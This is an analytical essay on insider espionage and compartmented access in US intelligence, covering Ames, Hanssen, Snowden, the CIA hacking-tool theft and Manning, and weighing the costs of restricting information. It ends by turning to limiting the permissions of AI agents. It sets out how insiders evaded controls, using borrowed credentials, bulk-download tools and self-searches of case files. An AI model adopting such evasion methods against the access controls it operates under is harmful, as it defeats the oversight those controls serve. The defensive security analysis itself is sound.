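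Ames's terminals also had floppy disk drives, which Hitz called a serious vulnerability. The Senate committee's 23 recommendations included redesigning the CIA's computer systems so that people could not download information to portable disks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994).

The CIA tightened access once during the Ames case, in January 1986, when his division introduced what the Senate committee calls "draconian measures". Only the few officers working on a Soviet operation could then read messages from the field about it. New cases then appeared to survive, which is some evidence that compartments work, because Ames was still employed and still in touch with the KGB. But he left for Rome later that year, and his handlers may have become more patient, since they had told him they regretted endangering him by arresting so many sources at once.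 The improvement probably made him harder to catch, because some officials later concluded that whatever had caused the losses was no longer a problem.

Compartments are also supposed to help after a loss by giving investigators a short list of suspects. The CIA assigned four officers to look for the cause of its losses in 1986, but the search almost stopped between 1988 and 1990. Two CIA officers and two from the FBI took it up again in 1991. Their report of March 1993 concluded that there was a spy in the CIA and listed employees who had had access to the betrayed cases. The CIA Inspector General found that Ames had access to all of them, and his name had come up repeatedly.

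Access lists narrowed the field, but investigators needed other evidence to identify Aldrich Ames. He had paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000, and a colleague reported his spending in late 1989. In August 1992 the team matched deposits in his bank account to his meetings with a Soviet official. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* reported that information from a former Communist intelligence officer let the FBI focus on him in May 1993. Agents arrested him on February 21, 1994.

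Secrecy inside the CIA slowed the search as well. Managers kept the team small to avoid alerting a spy. Hitz also blamed excessive compartmentation for widening the gap between the counterintelligence officers and the Office of Security, which ran the agency's polygraph tests. When Ames took a polygraph in 1991, his examiners did not know everything the counterintelligence officers knew about his finances, and he passed.

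### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen became an FBI agent in January 1976 and spied for Moscow during three periods between 1979 and his arrest on February 18, 2001. The Webster Commission estimated that he handed over 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes in more than 40 deliveries. Federal authorities learned of the first period only after he was arrested and began to cooperate.

Several of Robert Hanssen's jobs legitimately gave him wide access. In the early 1980s he prepared the budget books that described all of the FBI's intelligence and counterintelligence operations to Congress. Later he worked in the unit that analyzed Soviet intelligence. He usually passed on material that crossed his desk or came up in conversation.

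He also collected information he had no reason to see. He walked into meetings uninvited, and he returned to units he had left, where he talked to former colleagues about classified work and logged on to their computers. In 1993, when he was in charge of another unit, he went back to his old section and produced summaries of its double-agent cases to show to a Russian officer. The people in his old section apparently still treated him as one of them.

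He once took a volume from headquarters containing Top Secret and special access program information about a program for use after a nuclear attack. He photographed it in the back seat of his car and returned it. Even under special access rules, a volume's absence may go unnoticed if it is returned the same day. The commission recommended occasionally checking people as they leave headquarters and requiring a PIN to use photocopiers.

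In his last period of spying, Hanssen relied almost entirely on the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's main investigative database since 1995. It held material up to Secret, and most or all FBI staff could use it. Staff who opened a case could restrict its file to people with a role in the case or to the field office where the case began. For cases involving human sources, the system by default limited access to people with a role in the case.

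The commission thought these restrictions kept people out when staff used them properly, but many agents, particularly at headquarters, did not know they existed. About 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have had tighter restrictions, and much of the rest was open to everyone.

Staff exposed even restricted documents. They often filed a second copy in an unrestricted administrative file, and they wrote open summaries, which Hanssen found "very revealing". Hanssen had no administrator's rights on the system and apparently did not hack into any of its files. "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system," he said later. The restrictions may also have been weaker than the commission's general verdict suggests. In 1995 the New York office gave a student intern an ordinary account on a trial version, and the intern opened several restricted files in one afternoon.

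Hanssen used the same database to check whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his name in several spellings, his home address, the places where he left packages for the Russians, and words such as "espionage". He worked out from one poorly restricted file that the FBI had closed its investigation of another suspect and might investigate him next.

The system recorded all of this, but FBI staff generally did not review the logs. After his arrest, Hanssen told the commission that he probably would not have made such searches if they had, and that monitoring might have prevented some disclosures, though this is only his guess. Still, searches like these are easier to detect than heavy reading. An alert on anyone who looks up their own name and address in the FBI's espionage files would flag a few people who were only curious, but probably not thousands.

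The best evidence in this case that a barrier worked comes from agents who broke the FBI's policy that every office put all its case documents on the system. Intelligence agents in New York distrusted the system after the 1995 trial and generally kept certain national security files off it. The Washington office had put some of its files on, and Hanssen compromised many of the sources run by that office's Russian intelligence units. He endangered only two human sources run from New York, and both were in the system because other offices had uploaded paper documents that New York sent them.

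This was not a controlled comparison, and the commission does not give the number of sources each office ran. The comparison also seems to apply only to the database, since Hanssen had betrayed sources years earlier while working in New York. But the two exceptions strengthen the case for New York's approach, because both sources were exposed when someone else uploaded the files. Agents who investigated espionage also generally kept their case files off the system, and Hanssen does not appear to have discovered the investigation of himself.

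Ames and Hanssen gave Moscow several of the same names. In his first period of spying, Hanssen identified a senior Soviet military intelligence officer known as Top Hat. Ames later identified him too, and the Soviets executed him in 1986. In October 1985 Hanssen named three other recruits whom Ames had apparently betrayed at around the same time. Perfect compartments at the CIA would not have saved these men, because the FBI knew about them too. Anyone on either agency's access list can betray a source known to both.

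### Edward Snowden

Snowden moved to Hawaii at the end of March 2012 to work for Dell, a contractor, at an NSA site. His job as a systems administrator included moving large numbers of files between servers. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) dates his first mass downloads to July 12, 2012.

Snowden needed little technical skill. The network had two tools that administrators used to download many pages automatically for legitimate work. Snowden gave these tools lists of addresses, and when pages had consecutive numbers he wrote short programs to generate the lists. He also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives. Several co-workers gave him their security credentials, apparently without knowing his purpose, and he used these to reach information his own account could not open. One of those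 co-workers later lost his clearance and resigned.

The NSA's monitoring did not flag Snowden's copying because moving large amounts of data was his job. In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was much fuller than other people's and asked what he was doing. Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties.

In late March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. He could not copy files in the same way from his new desk, so he went back after hours to his old one, a twenty-minute drive away, though his new job gave him no reason to be there. He flew to Hong Kong that May. Booz Allen reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day the *Guardian* published the first story and almost 11 months after the mass downloads began.

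Some barriers stopped him for a time. If he needed his colleagues' credentials, the network must have refused him some files. At an earlier posting he had tried and failed to get information about the war in Iraq that was unrelated to his job. In 2010 the CIA refused him access to its information because of an entry in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. The NSA had missed this entry when it took him on in 2009 because it checked the database about three weeks too early.

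He took the documents from two classified networks, the NSA's internal one and JWICS, which Teixeira later used. The public version of the committee's report does not list the compartments he got into, so readers cannot tell whether any of the most restricted ones kept him out.

The best-known figure from the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence is that Snowden removed 1.5 million documents. The committee called this number "estimated" when it released the declassified version of its report, and elsewhere its wording varies between "more than" and "nearly" 1.5 million. The figure covers what the government thinks he copied from the networks, not what he read, published or gave to anyone. By August 2016 news organizations had published or referred to fewer than 1,500 of the files, less than a tenth of one percent.

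Snowden insists that he has not shared the full set with anyone. The committee cited a Russian legislator who said that Snowden had shared intelligence with Moscow, but that is weak evidence of how much, if anything, he handed over. The Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents as a precaution, whereas the intelligence agencies assessed the damage from only a small subset. The 1.5 million figure is more useful for judging how much a single administrator could copy than for judging the harm.

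People also dispute whether the committee was fair to Snowden. Its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, and its senior Democrat, Adam Schiff, both endorsed the report. But the committee staff did not interview Snowden or his NSA co-workers and supervisors, partly to avoid disturbing a future trial. They relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with those colleagues. The committee was responsible for overseeing some of the surveillance programs Snowden exposed.

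The committee states in its summary that Snowden never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but mentions in a footnote that one of his associates claimed to have seen official records showing that he received one in June 2004. Barton Gellman, a journalist to whom Snowden had given documents, published a rebuttal of this and others of the committee's claims.

These disputes mostly concern Snowden's honesty and motives, and have less bearing on the account of how he copied the files. That account relies heavily on the NSA's technical reconstruction, and it is easier to believe because it embarrasses the agency.

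### Two-person control of administrators

The House committee argued that a few fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him altogether. The NSA could have automatically detected misuse of the download tools, disabled removable media on the computers of people who did not need to use it, and required two people for every transfer to removable media.

Two-person control nearly eliminates the risk from lone traitors for the sensitive actions it covers, because an administrator cannot carry them out alone. For example, an administrator can copy a folder to a portable drive only after a colleague, logged in separately, has examined and approved the request. In the hypothetical agency, if the ten administrators turn disloyal independently of each other, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 1%, and the chance that at least two are is about 1 in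 22,000.

The larger risk is an honest colleague who doesn't check carefully. Snowden's co-workers gave him credentials without understanding why he wanted them, and people who trust a colleague that much might also approve a transfer without reading the request. If approval needs only a password, they might share that too.

Requiring a physical token as well as a password makes such lending harder. The CIA's inspector general found in 2016 that the agency had not yet introduced this requirement. Wyden complained in 2020 that JWICS reportedly still lacked it, although a defense intelligence official had spoken of an upgrade the year before.

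After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA drew up a list of improvements called "Secure the Net", which included two-person control of transfers to removable media, fewer privileged users, and fewer people authorized to move data off the networks. The House committee also directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to Tier 3 administrators and some Tier 2 administrators.

In July 2014, more than a year after the first stories, the NSA had not finished many of the improvements, including two-stage controls for administrators. Four were still outstanding in August 2016. That month the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or fully introduced the technology to oversee what they did. The agency had a very strong reason to restrict its administrators, but had only partly done so after more than three years. These findings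 are ten years old and don't show how the NSA controls its administrators today.

### The CIA's hacking tools

On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which became known as Vault 7. The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force concluded in the report attached to Wyden's letter that a CIA employee had stolen the data in spring 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes.

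The tools were on the development network where the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence wrote and stored software. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. Users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and no effective controls prevented them from copying files to removable media.

Sharing an administrator password lets ordinary users bypass the limits on their own accounts. It also makes logs less useful, because they identify the account but not the person using it.

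The center's network was accredited and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The CIA monitored its main office network fairly well, but it let units run separate "mission systems" for speed and flexibility and decide how far to police themselves. Its security reviews of privileged users concentrated on the main network and left out those on mission systems, as well as developers with unusually wide access.

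The task force estimated that the thief took at least 180 gigabytes and possibly as much as 34 terabytes, or between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. The range is so wide because the network had no user activity monitoring and no thorough server logs. The CIA learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it.

The task force judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code, even though WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive. Gold was better protected than the rest of the network, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools from elsewhere on the network, although the newer ones in Gold were easier to use.

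The publication record is only suggestive, because WikiLeaks may have held material back. Size probably mattered if the thief was short of time. At 100 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for an external drive, copying 180 gigabytes takes half an hour and copying five terabytes takes almost 14 hours. But if the thief took 34 terabytes, size alone would not have protected a folder of several terabytes. The judgement also concerns only what WikiLeaks possesses, so the thief may have copied the folder and never passed it on.

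The better protection is the most interesting of the task force's reasons, but the excerpt the Justice Department released does not describe it. The effect of size is easier to reproduce. An agency could limit how much data an account can export in a day, so that copying a whole archive would take weeks and colleagues would have more time to notice.

### The cases compared

| | Ames | Hanssen | Snowden | Hacking tools |
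|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | CIA counterintelligence branch chief, then other posts | FBI counterintelligence agent and manager | NSA contract administrator, then analyst | CIA software engineer |
| What the job required | Details of Soviet sources, in his 1983–85 post | His own units' cases and projects | Moving files as an administrator, analyzing foreign networks as an analyst | Code for his own projects |
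| What he could reach | Soviet cases worldwide, and later double-agent files he did not need | Much of the case database, and former units' computers | Much of two classified networks, and colleagues' drives | Much of the development network |
| What he took | More than 100 operations and 30 sources | About 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes | A reported 1.5 million documents | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes |
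| Time before detection | Almost nine years | 22 years, with long gaps | Almost 11 months | About a year |
| Barriers missing or defeated | Package checks, limits on computer access | File restrictions, log reviews | Controls on copying, separate credentials | Compartments, separate passwords, monitoring |
| Barrier that may have held | Tighter access from 1986 | New York's refusal to upload files | Refusals before he borrowed credentials | The Gold folder |

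The CIA noticed that it was losing sources within months of Ames's first handover, but it took nine years to catch him. In the other three cases, the agency concerned did not know about most of the theft while it was happening, although an internal FBI report in the 1980s raised the possibility that the KGB had inside knowledge.

Hanssen's 6,000 pages average less than one a day over 22 years, whereas Snowden's reported total averages more than 4,500 documents a day, a rate that computers made possible.

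But the amount an insider takes is a poor guide to the harm. In June 1985 Ames carried out not much more than five pounds of paper, or about 500 sheets, and it helped to destroy most of the CIA's network of Soviet sources. An agency that watched only for large downloads would miss someone like him.

### Failures that lead to inquiries

Officials investigated these four cases because the losses were exceptionally large. The Webster Commission cites a count of 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, and few of those cases led to a public inquiry on this scale. A spy who can reach only a little material because of compartments does less damage and attracts less attention. An insider who asks for a file, is refused and gives up may leave no trace except a line in a log. At the FBI, when someone tried to open some of the most restricted files, the agent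 in charge received a notice called a "silent hit". The commission does not report how many of these notices were sent, which would have been a useful measure of how often the barrier worked.

In most of the four cases, the compartment was missing or staff had not switched on the restriction, so the insider never had to defeat it. These cases therefore do not show that compartments fail.

The fact that major losses occurred where compartments were missing doesn't show that compartments would have prevented them. Suppose 90 of 100 disloyal insiders work in offices without proper compartments. If compartments are useless and every insider has a 20% chance of causing a major loss, there will be about 20 major losses, about 18 of them in offices without proper compartments. Inquiries will find that compartments were missing in about 90% of the cases, but only because 90% of the insiders worked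 in offices without them.

If 90% of offices lack compartments and compartments have no effect on the risk of a major loss, about 90% of losses will occur in offices without them. If compartments cut the risk from 20% to 2%, that share rises to about 99%. Four cases are too few to distinguish 90% from 99%. The chance that all four losses would occur in offices without compartments is about 66% if compartments are useless and 96% if they cut the risk tenfold, so even that result would be only slight evidence in their favor.

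Comparisons within a single case are more informative, because the same insider, with the same skill and motives, could try to reach both well-protected and badly protected files. New York's files and the Gold folder fared better than the files around them, and the CIA's new Soviet cases fared better after January 1986. Each result has a rival explanation, but chance differences between insiders cannot explain any of them. Agencies could collect more evidence of this kind by recording, after every betrayal, what the insider tried and failed to open.

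Where barriers existed, the insiders mostly got past them with help from colleagues or because of careless filing. Snowden borrowed credentials, and Hanssen read open summaries of restricted documents. These methods would probably also work against many newer systems, since the software was already enforcing its rules correctly.

Inquiries also tend to overstate how easily better controls would have caught the insider. The Webster Commission wrote that an auditing program "would surely have flagged" Hanssen's searches about himself. Its members already knew who the spy was and which searches mattered, but an auditor at the time would have seen those searches mixed in with everyone else's. Hanssen might also have stopped searching if he had known someone was checking. The FBI would then have lost the clue, but Hanssen would have had to spy without knowing whether he was under investigation.

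The people in these cases may not be typical of disloyal insiders. Ames was careless, and Snowden revealed his own identity. More cautious insiders may never appear in an inquiry. The CIA's task force acknowledged that if the thief had given the hacking tools to a foreign government instead of a publisher, the agency might still not have known they were gone.

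## What compartments cost

Compartments limit what a disloyal insider can take by keeping information from most cleared people. Nearly all of those people are loyal, and some of them could have used the information. The harm from withholding it is harder to measure than the harm from a theft, because people seldom find out that a report they never saw would have changed their minds.

### Pearl Harbor

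In 1941 American codebreakers were decrypting Japanese communications. On June 23 Army and Navy intelligence agreed that nine people could receive the results, essentially the top civilian and military officials concerned with national security. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly see the messages. Nobody had pieced them together or compared them with information from other sources when Japan attacked the fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7.

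This account comes from *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA*, an internal CIA study from 1977, which attributes the failure "in no small measure" to the mishandling of compartmented intelligence.

The officers had good reason to keep the list short, because Japan could have changed its codes if it had learned that Americans were reading its messages. It is also uncertain what the commanders would have done with the messages. But the nine recipients were probably too busy to study intercepts for patterns, and the list left out people who would have had to act on a warning.

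The war soon increased the number of people with access. The two codebreaking units had 674 staff in 1941 and more than 16,000 in Washington alone by the end of the war, and thousands of other people received what they produced. The number kept growing for decades because each new way of collecting intelligence added people who needed the results.

### What the CIA found in 1977

By 1977, 86% of CIA employees had approval for communications intelligence and 60% for TK, the satellite system. 40% had access to a third system, whose name censors removed before the study's release. In 1975 the office that distributed reports inside the agency sent out 444,870 compartmented reports and 98,551 others. The author estimated that compartmented intelligence took up about half of the agency's working hours.

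A questionnaire suggested that this system worked well. The 163 employees who answered were not a random sample, but they resembled the workforce in their jobs, grades and length of service. Of these, 73% said that nobody had denied them compartmented information and that they regularly received what they needed.

However, an analyst who has never heard of a report can't ask for it, and so has no refusal to mention. The 73% figure is fair evidence that the CIA handled requests well, but it shows very little about failures like Pearl Harbor. Interviews with people who worked closely with the compartments revealed more problems.

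The most serious drawback was fragmentation. Each compartment covered a technique, such as photography or interception, so information about one subject was split among several compartments that required separate approvals. If an informant described a new Soviet missile, an analyst could ask for satellite photographs to check the story only if he knew roughly what the satellites could do. If the sun's angle spoiled the picture, he also had to know that he could request another at a different time of day. Only the operators needed to know how the satellite did this, but the rules made little provision for people who needed to know more than a reader and less than an operator. Some analysts never asked for photographs because they did not know they could.

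A military analyst quoted in the study thought that such gaps mattered little day to day but could be disastrous when an enemy was preparing a surprise. In 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship. Most analysts had not known the ship was there, so they had no reason to raise the alarm about unusual North Korean naval activity.

In the hypothetical agency with 20 compartments, only about five ordinary employees could piece together a warning split between reports in two compartments, and none could if it were split across three.

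Compartments also affected how people behaved. Letters on a badge showed which compartments its owner had joined, and some employees collected approvals as a mark of status. Analysts without these approvals expressed their views less confidently, especially after a colleague told them they lacked the clearances. Some took exclusion as a challenge and got the information from friends. Others put codewords on their papers to attract attention, which added to overclassification.

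The most worrying finding for insider risk was that people admitted to a compartment often believed they had a certified need-to-know for everything in it. Air Force staff made much the same mistake about their classified network more than 40 years later. An earlier study had found that Top Secret documents were controlled more loosely in communications intelligence channels than they would have been outside them. But few people would take codeword material home, even among those who took home other classified papers. The author concluded that the psychological side effects reduced security on balance, though he also found that broad access had apparently not caused significant security problems.

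Limits on membership could also fail to limit how many people knew a secret. The Navy gave the CIA a fixed number of places in some small compartments, and by one estimate the agency's electronic intelligence staff needed ten times as many places in one of them. Managers coped by briefing people in, debriefing them and giving their places to others. Membership stayed small at any one time, but people who had left still remembered what they had read.

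Staff could release compartmented information more widely by sanitizing it, which means removing whatever reveals the source. Sanitizing was slow, and the manual for satellite material dated from 1956. Two experienced analysts admitted that, under deadline pressure and without precise guidance, they quickly cut everything that looked sensitive. By one estimate, sanitizing removed between a quarter and a third of the information.

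The study proposed several remedies:

- The Director of Central Intelligence would have to agree to any new compartment that restricted the flow of information between agencies.
- Officials would review compartmented information every year and release whatever was no longer sensitive to ordinary classified channels.
- Most communications intelligence, and perhaps all satellite pictures, would move down to Secret or Confidential.
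- One office would record all access approvals, because nobody at the CIA could look up every approval that a person held.
- A single compartment for sources and methods would eventually replace all the others, with separate need-to-know criteria for collectors, processors, analysts, policymakers and other readers.

The last proposal would have removed the compartments separating techniques and relied more on need-to-know, but many members already thought that being admitted settled whether they needed to know.

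### The 1994 attempt to simplify

In February 1994 the Joint Security Commission, a panel appointed by the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence, counted more than 300 sensitive compartmented information (SCI) compartments, down from over 800, and more than 100 Defense Department special access programs. *Classification Management*, a chapter of its report, describes program managers who each set their own security rules and had to protect everything in a compartment because nobody had identified the part that mattered. A general compared protecting everything to using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field when four could protect home plate.

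The commission also found that information reached military users too late. During the Gulf War, one officer regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe, where they got intelligence released from its compartments and carried back as much paper as they could. Combatant commanders insisted that intelligence had to be at the Secret level to be useful to them.

The commission proposed one classification level with two degrees of protection, and a single control channel for everything in the stricter degree. It also recommended dividing reports with a "tear line". People who need to know the source can read the part above the line, and those who only need to act on the information get the part below it, marked Secret.

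President Clinton's Executive Order 12958, issued in 1995, kept the three levels and rejected the proposed single channel, according to a 1999 status table from Joint Security Commission II, a follow-up panel. The table lists most of the other proposals on compartments as implemented, but it usually cites the same two documents. One is a memorandum dated January 1994, the month before the original commission reported, so unless the date is a misprint, it can't have been a response to the report. The table is better evidence that agencies had set up committees to review compartments than that the committees had closed any.

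| Proposal | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Central approval of new compartments | 1977 | Obama's order has a similar rule for special access programs about intelligence sources and methods |
| Satellite pictures at lower levels | 1977 | By 1994 agencies were releasing a significant amount outside compartments |
| Central record of approvals | 1977 | Intelligence agencies now share a clearance database |
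| Regular reviews to shrink compartments | 1977 and 1994 | Joint Security Commission II listed them as continuing in 1999 |
| A single compartment or control channel | 1977 and 1994 | Clinton rejected it in 1995, and SI, TK and HCS remain separate |
| One classification level | 1994 | Clinton rejected it in 1995 |

The study may have had no influence on the changes that match the CIA's 1977 proposals, since other panels were making similar suggestions. Agencies accepted reviews and records more readily than any plan that would have taken away their own compartments.

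### The FBI opens its files

Robert Hanssen's arrest in February 2001 showed how much an insider could take from the FBI's main case database. Eight months later the bureau gave its staff access to more of that database, because agents investigating the September 11 attacks had complained that restricted files were blocking their leads.

On October 3, 2001, headquarters ordered staff to enter every case in the database. Nobody could restrict or withhold a case without an assistant director's approval. On October 10, headquarters announced in a second message that many existing restrictions would end that evening. Three types of case lost the strictest automatic protection, and 16 others, including international terrorism, lost a weaker form. Agents had less than a day to check their files and ask for exceptions.

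The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, the Webster Commission, accepted that the change might make sense for the investigation but objected that the FBI had made it almost without consulting its own security staff. The change opened information from Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) warrants to agents who had no need to know it and could use it in criminal cases only under tight legal limits. On October 12 the FBI's general counsel ordered a warning on newly uploaded FISA material. But the database had no separate category for FISA cases, so staff could not easily find the older files and restrict them again.

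The Webster Commission also found that restrictions caused problems. Agents sometimes needed one of the most tightly restricted files when nobody with access was available. The New York office's refusal to upload its files probably protected its sources from Hanssen, but it left gaps in the FBI's records, so other investigators could miss information that might have helped them. Some espionage investigators had built separate databases that the security staff did not supervise.

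The FBI could have opened the terrorism files only to agents working on the attacks and left other restrictions in place. So many agents were following leads that this might have kept few people out of those files, but it would have protected unrelated ones.

### The case for sharing

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described several ways that information failed to reach people. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later a hijacker. Others could have got it on request, but nobody asked. In other cases agencies distributed information only through a compartmented channel, or could not share it when asked.

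The commission argued that need-to-know relies on predicting who will need a piece of information, which nobody can do reliably when the threat is unfamiliar. Officials also had reason not to share, because they risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much and none for sharing too little. The commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture, in which agencies would have a duty to make information available because taxpayers had paid for it.

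Under this approach, authors would write a report's facts separately from its sources and methods, starting with the most shareable version that still made sense. A reader who needed more could query the network, which would grant or refuse access under set rules and record the query. Access would still be restricted, but the controls would apply to particular data instead of to a whole network.

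The al Hazmi example supports only part of this argument. Removing a restriction would not have helped if nobody was looking for the information, so the commission's proposal for searchable databases across agencies matters more in that case than any change in need-to-know. Cases in which information stayed in a compartment, or someone asked for it and was refused, are better evidence against strict limits.

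Within about two years, one commission studied a betrayal and recommended tighter access, and another studied a missed warning and recommended wider access. Each was probably right about the failure it studied, but neither had a good way to measure the harm that the existing policy had prevented.

Congress acted on the case for sharing by passing the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and required measures to improve the sharing of terrorism information, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

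### Manning and the Secret network

The Defense Department created the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, in the mid-1990s. It works like a classified internet, with web pages and search engines. In *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011), Takai, the department's chief information officer, and Ferguson, a senior intelligence official, told a Senate committee that SIPRNet connected about 2,000 of the department's locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 users at them, each with a Secret clearance.

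In 2010 WikiLeaks published thousands of documents about the war in Afghanistan, 400,000 logs from the Iraq war, and then State Department cables. The source was Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, who was convicted by a court-martial in 2013. Investigators suspected that she had copied material from SIPRNet to a compact disc, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011).

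Manning did not need a high clearance to read any of this. Takai and Ferguson named the large amount of data with little or no access control as a major factor in the leak. Many sites on the network had no restrictions, and the rest mostly relied on passwords, which take a lot of work to manage for so many users. Ferguson admitted at the hearing that the department had taken "a risk" so that forces could access any database, as reported in Route Fifty's *DOD need for info-sharing speed backfired with WikiLeaks* (2011).

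The department's quickest remedy was to stop bulk copying. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on about 88% of its SIPRNet computers. The rest could still write to it under strict controls, such as requiring two people at designated machines. The department was also installing software that reports every unauthorized attempt to write data. It planned to issue 500,000 smart cards by the end of 2012, so that logs would show who had opened what and sites could grant access based on people's jobs.

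These measures would have made Manning's copying much harder without necessarily changing what she could read. Takai and Ferguson warned that access based on jobs could keep a financial analyst away from large amounts of intelligence, but a general intelligence analyst, a job close to Manning's, would still need "enormous amounts of data". A rule based on region might have kept an analyst in Iraq from reading most of the world's embassy cables, but not the Iraq logs.

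In November 2010 the State Department cut off access to its cable database from SIPRNet. Kennedy (2011), the department's under secretary for management, explained in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* that the database remained available on JWICS, the more restricted network, and that the department still sent cables automatically to more than 65 agencies based on their stated needs. The change excluded many people with only Secret clearances, but Snowden and Teixeira later took documents from JWICS.

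Serbu, a Federal News Network reporter, reported that James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, worried the leak would discourage information sharing. The Markle Task Force, whose ideas the 9/11 Commission had praised, told the senators that the government should not conclude from the leak that it ought to share less. Neither the Defense Department's written statement nor Kennedy's contains figures on whether sharing had fallen.

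President Obama's *Executive Order 13587* (2011) called for classified information to be shared immediately and securely with authorized users around the world. Agencies had to name a senior official responsible for sharing and protection, set up a program to detect insider threats, and assess their own compliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *White House issues order to plug future WikiLeaks*. The government thus relied more on monitoring and copying controls, and kept much of the wide access that followed September 11.

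### Fewer people who can object

A small compartment excludes people who would leak, but also people who would notice waste, error or lawbreaking and report it through proper channels. Suppose one in every 200 people who know about a badly run project would report the problem. The chance of at least one report is more than 99% if 1,000 people know about the project, but 18% if only 40 do. The real rate is unknown and probably differs between projects, but the chance always falls as the group shrinks.

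The Congressional Research Service (1989) described a similar problem for Congress, which needed enough information about "black" programs to make sound decisions without an unacceptable risk of disclosure or theft. For waived programs, the most sensitive kind, the law now lets the Defense Department share some details with only a few committee leaders.

A case from 1994 shows how secrecy can hide duplication. Two military services and the Department of Energy had programs for the same application of a technology, which the Joint Security Commission did not name. One service ran a Top Secret special access program, protected by guards authorized to use deadly force. The other ran a Secret special access program, protected by little more than tight need-to-know. The Energy Department treated the work as ordinary Secret information. The three managers knew about one another's programs but refused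 to agree on a common standard, so a spy could have targeted the least protected one.

In this case the managers knew about the duplication, but if a program is unacknowledged, people working on the same technology elsewhere may not know it exists, and the government may pay for the same work several times. The Joint Security Commission also heard that the military had withheld some programs from the Director of Central Intelligence even though those programs affected national intelligence.

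Many people told the commission they believed that officials created such programs partly to limit oversight and speed up development, and others feared that nobody inside would question whether an activity was proper. These were opinions, not findings about particular programs. *2303 Full Classification Report* (2023) later made similar complaints, blaming the spread of special access programs for bloated budgets and slower innovation and calling the lack of oversight deeply concerning.

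There are strong reasons to keep some kinds of information in these programs secret. If an adversary learns how a new aircraft avoids radar, it can start work on a better radar before the aircraft enters service, and years of spending may be wasted. The Joint Security Commission wanted special protection to continue for technologies that give a significant advantage in battle and that an enemy could copy or counter. It also saw no need to change how the Defense Department reported its programs to Congress. Small teams may also work faster, but the same arrangements can help a manager avoid questions.

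The commission proposed a security oversight office with access to every program but no part in running them. By 1999 the department had given this task to an assistant secretary, according to Joint Security Commission II. Such an office adds little risk on average. If the hypothetical agency appointed ten inspectors who could read everything, the chance that a given document leaks would rise from 10.3% to 11.2%. But any one of them could betray all 20 compartments. Giving each inspector only a few compartments would reduce that danger but make it harder to notice that two programs were doing the same work.

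### Smaller compartments or wider access with logging

An agency can give people a little access and accept that they will miss things, or give them more and monitor how they use it. In the hypothetical agency, giving each person four compartments instead of two raises the number of ordinary employees who can read any given pair of related reports from about five to 31. It also raises the chance that a given document leaks from 10% to 19%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often a warning is split between compartments, which nobody knows.

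Logging doesn't lower the 19%, though it can shorten the time before someone notices a theft. Monitoring may also discourage honest analysts from following a hunch if they expect to have to explain every unusual search.

Small compartments are better when a single page can do great harm and few people need it, as with the names of informants that Ames betrayed. Wider access with logging is better for reports that do little damage individually and that unexpected people may need, such as routine embassy cables. Limits on copying matter most for these reports, because the harm comes from losing thousands at once.

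Many documents contain both kinds of information, so people keep proposing to divide them. The tear line of 1994 and the 9/11 Commission's shareable first version both separate the facts from the source. In 2011 Kennedy described a similar idea for cables. Cleared people could search by keyword and see a cable's subject line but not its text, then ask their own agency for a copy. Honest analysts would at least learn that the cable existed. A disloyal user could still collect subject lines in bulk but would have to request each text separately.

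This arrangement has drawbacks too. A subject line can reveal a secret, and enough harmless summaries may together reveal one. Authors short of time may cut too much from the shareable version, as the CIA's analysts did in the 1970s. Someone also has to answer requests for the full text, including at night and at weekends, because an analyst tracking an imminent attack cannot wait until Monday.

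## Limiting the permissions of AI agents: methods and test results

People need time to apply need-to-know, so most organizations grant access by job and accept that each person can reach more than any one task needs. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that this compromise is unnecessary for AI agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions in milliseconds.

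### What an agent holds

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, define an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A program called the runtime combines the user's request, a description of each tool and the agent's notes into one text. The model takes this text as input and outputs a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. The runtime carries out the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

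The model only produces text, so anything else the agent does depends on its tools and credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that other services accept as proof of authority. An assistant such as OpenClaw, which runs on its user's computer, needs credentials for the user's accounts and access to local files.

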